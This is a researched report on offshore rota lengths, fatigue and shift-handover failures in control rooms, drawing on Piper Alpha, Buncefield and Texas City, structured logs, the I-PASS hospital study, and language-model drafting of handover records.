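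Workers on 3/3 did worse on almost every measure. Of those who gave a definite answer, 63 per cent said that work mainly harmed their health, compared with 31 per cent on 2/2. Thirty-five per cent had fallen ill during a tour, compared with 26 per cent on 2/2. Both groups spend about half the year offshore, so extra time at sea does not explain the gap. On a questionnaire about psychological distress, 45 per cent of the 3/3 workers scored four or more out of 12, a level that suggests a possible problem, compared with 19 per cent of workers on 2/2 and 2/3 combined.

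The average fatigue score was 21.3 for 3/3 workers, 21.6 for people who changed between days and nights during a tour, and 18.5 for all respondents. The researchers' threshold for substantial fatigue was 19.8. Across all rotas, 28 per cent agreed that they had increasing difficulty concentrating at work and 20 per cent that they were making more errors, mostly towards the end of a tour. These answers are the most relevant to control rooms, but only 13 per cent of respondents had desk-based jobs.

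The accident records did not show the same deterioration. Lost-time incidents, in which someone is hurt badly enough to miss work, fell from 32 in the second half of 2014 to 25 in the second half of 2016. Using data from six companies, the researchers estimated that the rate had more than halved, but they had no staff numbers for 2016 and used the average of 2014 and 2018 instead. Dividing the two totals by the researchers' staff numbers gives a fall of only about 10 per cent, although the totals may cover more than the six companies. The amount of work offshore had also changed with the oil price, so neither employers nor unions can fairly use these records to show whether 3/3 is safe.

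The self-reports are hard to interpret because the new rota arrived together with job losses and lower pay, and many respondents said they now shared a cabin more often and slept in worse conditions. Someone angry about these changes may well blame the rota for back pain. Employers also differed a good deal. Dissatisfaction with the rota was much lower at the company with the fewest people on 3/3, but its staff may have been happier for other reasons. If Miles is right that tired people are poor judges of their own performance, a questionnaire could miss errors as well as exaggerate complaints.

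The survey is good evidence that people felt worse on three-week tours as UK contractors introduced them, but it cannot separate the effect of a third week from that of everything else that happened at the same time. The longer break ashore also failed to bring the expected benefit. A 2016 report by Stewart Research had suggested that it would improve performance and wellbeing, but 65 per cent of workers on 3/3 strongly agreed that they now found it harder to recover from a trip.

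The complaint extends beyond the North Sea. Australian Unions' *Health and safety in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2026) says long shifts and prolonged isolation from family add to psychological risk, though it does not compare tours of different lengths.

### What British guidance allows

British rules leave the choice largely to employers. Oil & Gas UK's *OIM Guidance for Offshore Rota and Rest Periods* (2012) notes that working-time law sets no maximum number of consecutive days offshore. It suggests a limit of one and a half times the normal tour or 24 days, whichever is less. A two-week tour can therefore run to 21 days, but a three-week tour can be extended by only three days if fog grounds the helicopter. Anyone who stays beyond 21 days needs written approval from the installation manager, who must first interview them and judge whether they are fit to continue.

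HSE expects companies to manage fatigue like any other hazard, and its *Working time* page still refers employers to an information sheet from 2018. According to Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* page, the regulator looks for a new fatigue assessment whenever a company changes its shift arrangements. Companies cannot rely on HSE's fatigue calculator for this assessment, because it is not suitable for typical offshore shift patterns, according to the Energy Institute's *Fatigue* briefing.

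### Two weeks or three for the same number of days

Oil & Gas UK counts 182 duty days a year for people who work equal time, whether two weeks on and two off (2/2) or three on and three off (3/3). The table compares the two patterns for a control-room post that needs one operator round the clock, and so four people in all. Each operator alternates whole tours of days and nights, and takes five nights to adapt. The sleep figures assume that everyone loses 45 to 50 minutes a night, as the Dutch day workers did. They also assume that the loss continues at the same rate through a third week, though nobody in that study worked one.

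| In a year | 2/2 | 3/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty days per operator | 182 | 182 |
| Tours per operator | 13 | 8.7 |
| Length of each break | 14 days | 21 days |
| Shift handovers missed during each break | 28 | 42 |
| Crew-change handovers at the desk | 52 | 35 |
| Duty days per operator after the 14th of a tour | 0 | 61 |
| Night shifts per operator before adapting | 33 | 22 |
| Sleep lost by the end of each tour | about 11 hours | about 17 hours |

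Longer tours cut crew-change handovers by a third and spare each operator about 11 nights a year of working while badly adapted to the night shift, a benefit the dispute has mostly overlooked. Each operator loses the same amount of sleep over the year, but on 3/3 more of that loss builds up before she gets a proper rest. A third of her duty days also fall in a third week, the period for which the evidence is weakest and most worrying.

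Those 11 nights may be hard to collect. Miles thought that accumulated sleep loss limits a run of night shifts to 14, unless people sleep as well by day as they do at home. A three-week tour means either 21 nights in a row or a change of shift partway through, which slows reactions.

By the practice-gap calculation, the extra week away matters mainly for daily and weekly tasks. An operator on 3/3 also has seven more days of plant changes to catch up on. No study described here compared operators' skills after two-week and three-week breaks, so the size of the extra week's effect on skill is unknown.

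For a supervisor who sleeps on site, two-week tours on a single shift look like the better default. Three weeks could make sense where travel takes days or where handovers are the main source of trouble, provided that operators have quiet single cabins and a say in the decision. The case for three weeks is weaker still for the imaginary gas-plant operator on 2-4, because with the same proportion of leave she would be away from the plant for six weeks at a time.

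The one problem fixed shifts leave in her rota is that on every second tour she comes back from leave straight onto nights, when her information is most out of date and her body clock is still set to days. The company cannot avoid those first nights, but it can keep planned restarts and changes to the automation out of them.

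## How handovers fail

Longer shifts and tours mean fewer handovers, but any handover can leave the incoming operator with the wrong idea of the plant. HSE divides a handover into three parts: the outgoing operator prepares, the two operators talk, and the incoming operator checks what she has heard.

In a handover, the incoming operator has a few minutes to rebuild an understanding that her colleague developed over 12 hours. Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, attribute handover errors to differences between the two people's mental models, which questions can reveal. They cite two nursing studies in which a list of past events gave a less accurate picture than an account of problems, possible explanations and intentions. An operator who hears only that the spare pump has been running since three o'clock doesn't learn what to do if it trips. She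 also needs to hear that her colleague suspects a faulty bearing in the main pump and wants a mechanic to check it before anyone restarts that pump.

### Five kinds of failure

The simplest handover failure is omission. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents related to shift-handover* (2019) describes a pesticide plant restarting after a long shutdown. Operators should have part-filled a tank with clean solvent and heated it before adding chemical residues, but they forgot. Nobody discussed the tank at the 06:00 shift change, and at 06:14 the day operator started its recirculation pump. At the end of that shift, an operator who had been busy helping a colleague did not tell the night crew that the concentration in the tank was high. The tank exploded and killed two people.

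Ambiguity causes a handover to fail when the incoming operator receives the information but misreads it. On the morning of 23 March 2005, a day operator at BP's Texas City refinery read a short log entry to mean that the night shift had put liquid only into a distillation tower, when they had also filled the heat exchangers and pipework. The colleague handing over could add little because he had not done the filling himself, and the man who had done it had left an hour early. Explosions that afternoon killed 15 people. Brazier (2007), a human-factors consultant who summarised the investigation report, notes that the night crew had not recorded which start-up steps they had completed, so the day crew had no second record to compare with the log.

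An operator may also leave something out because he thinks everyone knows it. Yokogawa's *Shift-Handover*, a blog post from a control-system supplier, gives the example of someone who starts a unit by an alternative method that he considers normal. He reports the start-up but not the method, and the next shift assumes he used theirs. This kind of omission is harder to prevent than forgetting, because the operator doesn't think the missing fact needs reporting.

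Responsibility can be unclear too. At Texas City, a day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and had no handover with anyone from the night shift, and BP did not require operations staff to hold one. EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* (2019) reports that HSE examined 16 offshore companies and found problems including poorly defined responsibilities, a lack of written guidance and little or no training.

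The fifth failure is an error that passes from shift to shift. Suppose a day operator tells his night colleague that a pipeline is filling tank 4 when it is filling tank 5. Twelve hours later she tells him the same thing, and he takes it as confirmation. Wilkinson and Lardner, in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, warn that 12-hour shifts make such errors more likely to persist, although having the same two people hand over to each other also helps them maintain a shared understanding. On tours with no mid-tour shift change, a fortnight may pass before anyone new hears the mistake.

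### Piper Alpha, 1988

The Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas. On 6 July 1988, pump B was running and the crew had isolated pump A for an overhaul that had not yet begun. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), workers had also removed pump A's pressure safety valve, which relieves excess pressure, and sent it to the workshop for recertification. They closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal disc that bolts over the end. Separate permits covered the pump and the valve.

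The valve was still off when the shifts changed. The operators discussed the work on the pump at handover but did not mention the valve, and nobody had recorded its removal in the control-room or maintenance logs. *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, gives this account, based on the report of Lord Cullen's public inquiry.

That evening pump B failed and would not restart (Marsh, 2023, *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak*). The night crew apparently then tried to bring pump A back into service. As far as they knew, its overhaul had not started, so they presumably thought it was ready to run. Condensate leaked through the flange, which was not fully tight, and ignited. The disaster killed 167 people.

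Cullen treated this sequence as the most likely one. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* explains that little physical evidence remained and that none of the platform's senior managers survived. The inquiry could completely rule out few of the many other causes it considered, but many of them would have required a series of unlikely events for which there was no evidence.

Nobody told the night crew that the valve was missing. What they did hear about the pump was true, but it may have misled them more than silence would have. If nobody had mentioned the pump, they might have looked harder for the reason it was off.

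Responsibility was also unclear. According to an unsigned account on the blog moonmetrix, maintenance staff and operators were supposed to inspect the work and sign off permits together. But operators were busy with their own handovers at that time of day, so maintenance staff got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office. The lead operators did not go through suspended permits when they changed shifts. The blog is a weak source for these details, but The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* reports that Cullen blamed both the handover and the permit system for the crew's ignorance of the valve.

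A better handover might have prevented the leak, but it would not have made the platform safer after ignition. The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kg of condensate fed the first explosion, which cut the main power and disabled the control room. The crew had switched the automatic fire pumps to manual to protect divers in the water, and after the explosion nobody could start them. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an oil fire then burned for 20 minutes before it broke through a pipe carrying gas from the neighbouring Tartan platform. Smoke kept people from reaching the lifeboats, and most of those who died were in the living quarters.

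### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield was an English fuel depot where three pipelines filled large storage tanks. On 11 December 2005 a tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. Wilkinson, who worked on the investigation, and Lardner trace confusion at the depot back over the four shift handovers before the accident.

All four took place when the pipelines were busy. Around those times, supervisors also had pipeline tasks that needed close attention for 30 to 40 minutes. One of the supervisors had been working on his own for only six weeks. On the Saturday, the day supervisor covered both the pipelines and the terminal, so he had two jobs to hand over. He was also working with a fairly new technician for the first time.

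The supervisors met face to face, usually for about ten minutes, with no agreed list of what to cover. If time was short, they passed things on by word of mouth without logging them. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Shift Handover After Buncefield*, add that handovers concentrated on a pipeline run by Total, at the expense of two run by another operator. The log had no proper section for the busiest pipeline. Nothing required the supervisors to go through the tank-gauge and control-system displays together, although the displays were in the room.

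By the night of the Buncefield accident, everyone in the control room had the same mistaken belief about which pipeline was feeding which tank. Wilkinson and Lardner say that a wrong or incomplete understanding had already persisted through some earlier handovers, which makes Buncefield the clearest example of an error carried from shift to shift. They do not say who first got it wrong or when, and they asked HSE to publish a fuller narrative.

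The gap in the log also reflects a misunderstanding about responsibility. Staff had traditionally left much of the control of that pipeline to others and reacted to what it delivered, even though the site was responsible for preventing major accidents in its own tanks.

Equipment also failed. Cowdrey (2023), in *Mitigating the hidden risks of start-up and shutdown operations*, lists a stuck tank gauge and a high-level switch that did not work. A working switch should have stopped the flow even though the supervisors were confused. A supervisor who knew which pipeline was feeding the tank could still have been misled by the stuck gauge. The shifts had also not kept maintenance and operations managers properly informed about the gauges, a failure that a check of shift-to-shift handovers alone would miss. Fatigue from long shifts and other problems with working hours made all this worse.

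### Handing over to someone who has been away for weeks

At an ordinary shift change, the incoming operator left the desk 12 hours ago, so the outgoing operator has a fair idea of what she knows. At a crew change he has to guess, because on the 2-4 rota she last handed over to someone else, and half of what has changed since then happened before he arrived. He may not think of those things as changes, because the plant has been that way since he came on board.

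Few of the changes look important when they happen. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management*, uses evidence to the inquiry to list several from the days before the disaster. The platform had changed how it processed gas, and one vessel now ran at 635 pounds per square inch instead of 250. The crew had got all three compressors working, replaced a leaking pressure switch on pump B with a higher-rated one, and repaired a leak on a methanol pump. To the people on board, most of these were finished jobs. Someone returning from leave would have needed to know about at least the vessel and the new switch to interpret an alarm from either.

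Such losses add up when information has to pass through more than one crew change. Suppose the plant changes in ten small ways every fortnight, and the outgoing crew has a 90 per cent chance of passing on each change it knows about. On a 2/2 rota, a returning operator has missed ten changes and is told of nine, on average. On 2-4 she has missed 20. The first ten must be passed on twice to reach her, so she hears of 8.1 of them on average, plus nine of the more recent ten. Her absence is twice as long, but she is unaware of about three changes instead of one. These figures are invented and assume that operators rely entirely on talking. A good log would weaken the effect, because she could read about the early changes instead of depending on two colleagues to remember them.

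Wilkinson and Lardner point out that the outgoing person is likely to be most tired at crew change, when transport problems can also disrupt the handover. They had heard of crews relying too much on a quick chat in the heliport lounge as one group arrived and the other left.

### What automation adds to the list

In a plant that people run by hand, the incoming operator can see much of what her colleague is doing. Automation adds things she may not see unless someone mentions them. The table lists five, with examples from the accidents above and the imaginary gas plant.

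| What the next operator needs to know | What she may wrongly assume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | The equipment will start by itself | Fire pumps on manual at Piper Alpha |
| Overrides | A safety system will step in | A shutdown trip at the gas plant that someone bypassed for a test |
| Suppressed alarms | No alarm means no problem | A separator alarm that someone silenced while waiting for a new sensor |
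| Pending actions | Nothing will happen until she acts | A compressor set to restart at four in the morning |
| Known faults | The reading on the screen is right | A tank gauge that has stuck before |

Suppressed alarms are probably the easiest to miss, since a screen with a silenced alarm can look as if nothing is wrong. Overrides are more dangerous, because they remove protection that the operator is relying on. The HSE guidance summarised by Wilkinson and Lardner treats any handover as high-risk if a safety system is overridden or out of action. HSE also warns that when companies centralise control, communication often suffers and operators can lose their overview of the real plant. A remote operator is therefore less likely to discover any of the five for herself.

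The incoming operator needs to know what actions are pending and the reason for each. The Mars rovers that landed in 2004 carried out commands that people on Earth had prepared overnight. Parke and Mishkin describe how, early in the mission, three shifts spent about 18 hours preparing the commands for the next Martian day. The second shift spent an hour face to face with the third, explaining the context of the plan and reviewing it together before anyone sent it. The extra handover created a risk of misunderstanding, but it also meant that people who had not written the plan checked it.

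Similarly, a log may show an incoming supervisor which task an AI agent will do next, but she also needs to know what her colleague was trying to achieve and which options he had already ruled out.

### How much research followed Lardner's

Much of the guidance on handover goes back to Ronny Lardner, who studied it for an unpublished master's thesis in 1992. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes a scheme he then worked on to improve handovers at BP's Grangemouth refinery. His literature review for HSE followed in 1996. HSE says the review covers theory and published incidents, and draws lessons for good practice. The Keil Centre, the consultancy Lardner founded, says the review also estimated how often handover errors cause or contribute to incidents. In the review, Lardner advised companies to give handover a high priority, consider communication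 skills when selecting shift workers, train existing staff and write procedures.

In 2012 Wilkinson and Lardner concluded that little original research had followed the thesis, that other industries had mostly adapted its findings, and that companies' main failing was not applying what they already knew. They reviewed only public material found through web searches, and noted that the nuclear industry publishes little of its work. They also worked for a consultancy that helps companies improve handovers, so they had a commercial interest in the view that companies should start applying existing advice.

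Wilkinson and Lardner's judgement still broadly holds for process plants, with some exceptions. Plocher and colleagues tested a more structured logbook with ten pairs of refinery operators, in an experiment that Wilkinson and Lardner do not mention. The Australian loader study presented in 2026 included first-hand observation of handovers in a remote control room. Both studies were small. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* summarises a review that analysed only 14 papers on energy production, 12 of which made reading the logs a top priority. None of this work measured what operators still don't know after a handover when they return from a month away.

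### Forty per cent of incidents in 5 per cent of the time

Articles that promote better handovers often say that start-up, shutdown and changeover take up less than 5 per cent of operations staff's time but account for 40 per cent of plant incidents. If that were true, incidents would be about 13 times as frequent in those periods as at other times. EHS Today and JPT's *Process safety and operational integrity rely on effective shift handovers* both attribute the figures to research by one unnamed oil and gas company.

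Yokogawa's blog post is more specific and cites the 2009 National Safety Conference of NPRA, an American refiners' association. The contents list of NPRA's *National Safety Conference and Exhibition 2009* (2009) has 19 papers, and none has handover, start-up or shutdown in its title. The closest are an evaluation of 12-hour shift rotations and an analysis of near misses. The figure could come from one of these papers or from an unpublished talk, but it could not be traced further. No source found names a company, gives a count of incidents or defines an incident.

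Another problem is that "changeover" can mean a change of shift, but plant staff also use it for a switch to another product, as in Chemical Processing's *Plant Quickly Boosts Production and Performance*. Sylvester-Evans uses it for Piper Alpha's switch to a different way of processing gas. The word seems at least as likely to mean a change in what the equipment is doing as a change of staff when it appears next to "start-up" and "shutdown".

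Later versions tie the claim more closely to handover. Wolters Kluwer's *How effective shift management prevents incidents* (2020) gives the 5 per cent as the time spent on handover alone. Chemical Processing's *Digitizing the Shift Changeover* (2023) lists shift handover first, ahead of start-up and shutdown. *Shift Handover Logbook and Safety Critical Knowledge Transfer* (Green, June 2026) applies the figure to American oil and gas facilities and calls it a direct result of informal handovers. Green's article and the Wolters Kluwer page both come from software vendors.

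A similar claim has a better source. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, by two ExxonMobil engineers, says that more than half of process safety incidents happen in the less than 10 per cent of time that plants spend in unusual conditions, such as start-up, shutdown and emergencies. They cite an analysis of past incidents that I. M. Duguid published in 1998. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* found no newer data readily available to confirm it. The CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, also considers start-ups and shutdowns much more hazardous than normal running. There is reasonable support, then, for the danger of start-up, but this evidence doesn't show that changing shifts is dangerous.

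Even if the 40 per cent figure is accurate and includes shift changes, it does not show how risky shift changes are. Two 15-minute handovers a day take up 2.1 per cent of the time, which leaves 2.9 per cent for start-ups and shutdowns. If handovers were no more dangerous than normal running, they would account for about 1 per cent of incidents and start-ups and shutdowns for about 39 per cent, which still adds up to 40. A count of this kind would also miss the accidents that matter most here, because the harm comes after the handover. At Texas City, the explosions came more than seven hours after the operators changed shifts.

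Yokogawa and EHS Today repeat the claim that half of all incidents in the process industry involve a handover error, but neither gives a source.

Parke and Mishkin cite a more useful figure from American air traffic control centres. In one study, a quarter of operational errors happened in the first 15 minutes after a controller was briefed and took over a position. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on how often controllers change positions. Wilkinson and Lardner, drawing on British research, give an interval of about an hour and a half. At that rate, the first 15 minutes make up a sixth of the time, and errors would be about 1.7 times as frequent then as later. If the American controllers changed every hour, errors would be no more frequent in the first 15 minutes than later.

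## Running a handover between shifts, crews and control rooms

A sound handover follows a fixed order. The outgoing operator writes a record and reviews it with the incoming operator. They inspect the live system, the incoming operator restates the situation, and they settle any open questions. Then they say aloud when responsibility passes. Each step has support from practice in at least one industry, but none of the research below tests the whole sequence.

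### From the written record to "I have control"

The outgoing operator should fill in the record during the shift, while he still remembers why he did things. If he has nothing to put under a heading, he should write "nothing to report", because a blank could also mean he forgot.

When the incoming operator arrives, the two operators go through the record at the desk. HSE recommends a face-to-face, two-way conversation in which both people take responsibility for getting the handover right. The incoming operator should therefore feel free to interrupt. In a doctoral thesis reviewing handover methods across several industries, Clark (2020) cites a warning that rigid checklists can turn a handover into a one-way report.

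The two operators then compare the record with the plant. Wilkinson and Lardner suggest that they page through the control-room displays together, so each can catch the other's wrong assumptions. If the record shows a separator in manual, the screen should too. It is better to finish any setup before talking. Clark cites a hospital study in which staff who prepared the monitoring equipment before talking handed over more effectively than staff who did both at once, and took no longer.

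Next, the incoming operator describes the state of the plant, what she expects to happen and what she will do if it doesn't. This goes further than read-back, in which the listener repeats the facts she has heard. Read-back works well for tank numbers and pressures, but she can repeat "the spare pump is running" without knowing why it is running. Restating does not replace checking the displays, because it cannot catch a mistake that both operators share, as happened with the supervisors at Buncefield.

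Every open question needs an answer or a named person who will find one by a set time. If the question affects safety and nobody can answer it, the incoming operator should be free to refuse to take over. Clark reports that space mission controllers commonly refuse to take over until they have had a spoken update.

Some airline crews mark the moment of transfer with a set exchange in which one pilot says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control". In a control room, the outgoing operator should stay responsible until the incoming operator gives a similar reply. In air traffic control, the incoming controller also plugs in a headset and listens before taking over, and the outgoing controller stays briefly afterwards to check that the new one is coping. This keeps a second person at the desk during the first few minutes, when the incoming controller is most likely to have missed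 something.

Managers have to protect the time set aside for handovers. Wilkinson and Lardner advise them to postpone important tasks, hold phone calls until the handover is over, and pay people for any extra time. At one British nuclear site, staff handed over individually, then both shifts met around the control desks for 15 minutes. Wilkinson and Lardner thought this arrangement had good features, but noted that the site still did not identify which handovers carried the most risk.

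### A sample record

The table shows how a record might look for the imaginary gas plant at 17:40 on a Thursday, twenty minutes before the night shift. The plant now has an AI agent that drafts maintenance plans.

| Heading | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | The platform has the whole plant. The land room is only monitoring. | Control log |
| Mode | All automatic except the level controller on separator 2, in manual since 14:20. | Screen |
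| Overrides | Vibration trip on compressor B is off for a test. Switch it back on by 20:00, even if the test is unfinished. | Permit and screen |
| Silenced alarms | Low-level alarm on separator 1, since Monday. New sensor due on Saturday. Compare the second gauge every two hours. | Alarm list |
| Next automatic action | Compressor A restarts at 04:00. Cancel this if B's trip is still off. | Sequence schedule |
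| AI agent | It proposes delaying the main pump's service by a month. Do not approve this before the mechanic reports. The supplier updated the model on Tuesday. | Agent log and outgoing operator |
| Known faults | The main pump may have a bad bearing. The spare has run since Tuesday. | Mechanic, unconfirmed |
| Intention | Hold output steady overnight, then return separator 2 to automatic. | Outgoing operator |
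| If the spare pump trips | Cut the flow and call the field operator. Do not start the main pump. | Outgoing operator |
| Open question | Why did separator 2's level start to swing? The instrument technician will report by 22:00. | Outgoing operator |
| Leaks or injuries | Nothing to report. | Outgoing operator |

The incoming operator can use the third column to judge how far to trust each entry. She can check the mode on her screen, but the report of a bad bearing is one mechanic's opinion. Adding the time someone last confirmed each entry would help, since a silenced alarm can stay on the list for weeks.

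The entries about intentions and the spare pump matter most because no display shows that information. Without it, the incoming operator might approve the agent's sensible-looking plan to delay the service.

### What a structured log adds

Plocher and colleagues tested whether more specific headings improve a handover. Ten pairs of operators, with a median of about 20 years in operations, took part on a simulator at the ENGEN refinery in Durban, South Africa. In each trial, one operator dealt with a power cut or a burst steam line, shut down a distillation unit and handed over to the other, who restarted it. The pair then swapped roles and faced the other fault.

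In the first trial, the outgoing operator used the refinery's existing log, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second, the log had a heading for each item on a handover checklist. The researchers scored both logs against a model written by experts at the refinery and tested what the incoming operator knew.

| Measure | General headings | Checklist headings |
|---|---|---|
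| Expected items in the log | 57% | 76% |
| Details the incoming operator recalled | 42% | 51% |
| Questions answered correctly during the restart | 49% | 56% |
| Length of handover | 4 min 40 s | 5 min 24 s |

Only the improvement in the log is clearly more than chance. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a difference as large as each of the other three, in either direction, 11 to 13 per cent of the time.

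The improvement in the log may also be partly due to practice, because every pair used the ordinary log, with its general headings, before the checklist. The researchers chose this order to keep operators from applying the checklist's lessons to the ordinary log, and they expected experienced people to gain little from practice. However, whoever wrote the checklist log had just taken over from a colleague using the ordinary one and had answered questions about what had happened, so they had a good idea of what the next person would need. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to include something for every heading on the checklist.

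The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group led by Honeywell, paid for the experiment, and three of the five authors worked for Honeywell. Both logs ran on Honeywell's software, so the comparison did not favour it over a rival's, but the company stands to gain if refineries decide they need structured electronic logs.

Even with the checklist, incoming operators could recall only about half the details straight after the briefing, so the handover record should stay open on the desk throughout the next shift.

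In the review *Identified handover tools and techniques in high-risk domains* (Clark, Stanton and Revell, 2019), energy sources mentioned the use of logs or other past information more often than any other handover method. This is apparently why the reviewers called it the industry's top priority. The trade-press claim that 12 of 14 energy papers made reading the logs a top priority comes from this review, which is also a chapter of Clark's thesis. The chapter gives 12 of 14 in its text but 14 of 17 in a table. Both figures count sources that discuss the method, so the claim does not show that 12 papers ranked it first or that any of them tested it.

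### The I-PASS study in hospitals

Medicine has better evidence that improving handovers can prevent harm. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned I-PASS, a handover format covering illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and a synthesis in which the incoming doctor restates what she has heard.

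Besides a checklist, the programme gave doctors a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, and feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handovers. The researchers compared the six months before the programme with the same months of the following year, covering a total of 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
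| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 | No clear change |

The third row matters because a general change in the patients or their treatment would probably have affected that kind of harm too. Doctors also passed on more of the information the researchers checked for, both in speech and in writing. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

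The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, although the doctors who classified each incident did not. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though chance could explain the rise. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8, and leaving out that hospital reduces the overall fall from 23 to about 17 per cent. The programme introduced the format, training and feedback at once, so nobody can tell how much the format itself contributed.

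According to Medical Xpress (2022), the researchers later took the programme to 32 hospitals, including some for adults. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) treats the benefit for junior doctors as clear, but says further study is needed on whether it lasts among more experienced doctors.

### What carries over to a control room

The hospital study supports the general approach of giving people a shared format, training them to use it, watching them use it and giving them feedback. This approach can also be used outside hospitals. The study also suggests that a more complete handover need not take much longer.

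The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. Many of the doctors were new to handovers, and only 60 per cent said they had been trained in them before the programme. Operators with 20 years' experience may have less to gain. A doctor also hands over a list of separate patients, while a plant is a single system in which a fault in one unit can disrupt the next. The study covered handovers between shifts, so it doesn't show how well the format would work for someone returning from a month's leave.

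The two settings also need different information. Clark contrasts medical handover formats, which convey an interpretation of the patient's condition, with a British air traffic format that lists facts such as air pressure and the runway in use. Control-room operators need both kinds of information, but the control system can supply most of the facts, so the handover conversation should concentrate on interpretation.

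A single plant has too few incidents to repeat the hospital study. Suppose it has 12 a year, and a new handover format cuts them by 23 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall by the usual statistical standard, the plant would need about 22 years of records before the change and another 22 after it. Counting what people leave out of their handovers is more practical.

### Letting a language model draft the record

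Large language models can save time on the written part of a handover. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, studied three hospitals in Taiwan where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted notes from patients' records. Nurses had to review and confirm each draft. The average time per patient fell from between 3.45 and 4.32 minutes to between 1.17 and 2.54 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift.

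The lowest of these averages, about 70 seconds, included both generating the draft and checking it, which leaves little time to compare the draft with the records behind it. The study compared one month before the change with three months after, and did not measure whether patients were safer. The software also drafted the section of recommendations for the next nurse, which nurses had previously written themselves in a blank box. The equivalent section in a control room would hold the outgoing operator's intentions, many of which do not appear in any log.

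Drafts can omit information as well as invent it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in medical notes written by language models. They found a 1.47 per cent rate of invented content and a 3.45 per cent rate of omissions, and judged 44 per cent of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one invention and a 12 per cent chance of containing at least one serious one. The rates combine 18 experimental set-ups, so they do not describe any particular product, and newer models may do better.

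In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten doctors who used such software gave 147 sets of comments on its summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive. Where the doctors found inaccuracies, they too reported missing or confusing information more often than invented details, and there may have been more gaps that they didn't notice. One summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate". A similar error in a plant record could change a "possible" bearing fault to a "confirmed" one.

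Human checking catches some of these errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one false entry, for a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry. Doctors writing by hand had left out the same items as the software in 21 of 36 notes, so the researchers thought the omissions were probably unimportant. These were discharge notes, so the next reader would not have been taking over at the bedside.

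A more careful method keeps track of where each fact came from. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) built a system that converts the machine's log and the worker's written account into two lists of facts. It matches the lists, marks conflicts and removes outdated facts. A language model then writes the report from the reconciled list.

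Bishop and colleagues tested the system on 13 half-finished tasks in a controlled environment. Using both sources preserved more useful information than using either alone. Their method kept about as much useful information as a language model that simply wrote a report from the same material, and it passed on substantially less wrong information. The scores estimate how much searching each report would save the next person, but nobody took over a task using one. The workers' accounts also contained a good deal of advice on strategy that the scores did not count.

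For the gas plant, the software could fill in the modes, overrides, silenced alarms and scheduled actions, with a source beside each. The outgoing operator would write the suspicions, intentions and contingency plans. Even a better model could not replace the operator's notes, because it cannot report a noise that nobody wrote down. If the supervised system is itself an AI agent, its own summary should not be the only account of its work, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may sincerely report it as finished.

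### When the incoming person has been away for weeks

At a crew change, the returning operator needs the ordinary record plus a history of what has changed since she left. Wilkinson and Lardner recommend keeping that history in a reading file. On the 2-4 rota, two other crews work during her break, so each has to add its own entries while on board.

The file should list lasting changes by equipment, with the old state, the new state and the reason. An entry such as "On 3 September the night crew raised the alarm limit on separator 1 from 60 to 70 per cent to stop false alarms" is more useful than 56 shift logs. A change that someone has since reversed can go at the end, unless the problem may return.

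The operator who relied on talking alone missed about three of 20 small changes. If each crew had written down 90 per cent of the changes during its own tour, she would have missed two. The file prevents news from being lost as it passes through two people, but she would still miss changes nobody recorded. The control system could find some of these by comparing its alarm limits, controller settings and software versions on the day she left with those on the day she returns. It could show that a setting had changed, though probably not why.

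The incoming operator should read the file before the conversation, so that she can spend the time asking about it. The energy industry favours longer handovers after longer absences, according to Clark. A long handover is difficult if she arrives on the helicopter that takes the outgoing operator away. The company can book him on a later flight, or arrange a call while he can still see the displays.

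### Passing control between rooms

In a control transfer, both operators may be well informed and still disagree about who is in charge. Beforehand, they should agree which equipment the transfer covers, who may give it commands, and when or why control will return. If the onshore control room is taking over one compressor for the night, they should record who watches its alarms and who handles the pumps that feed it.

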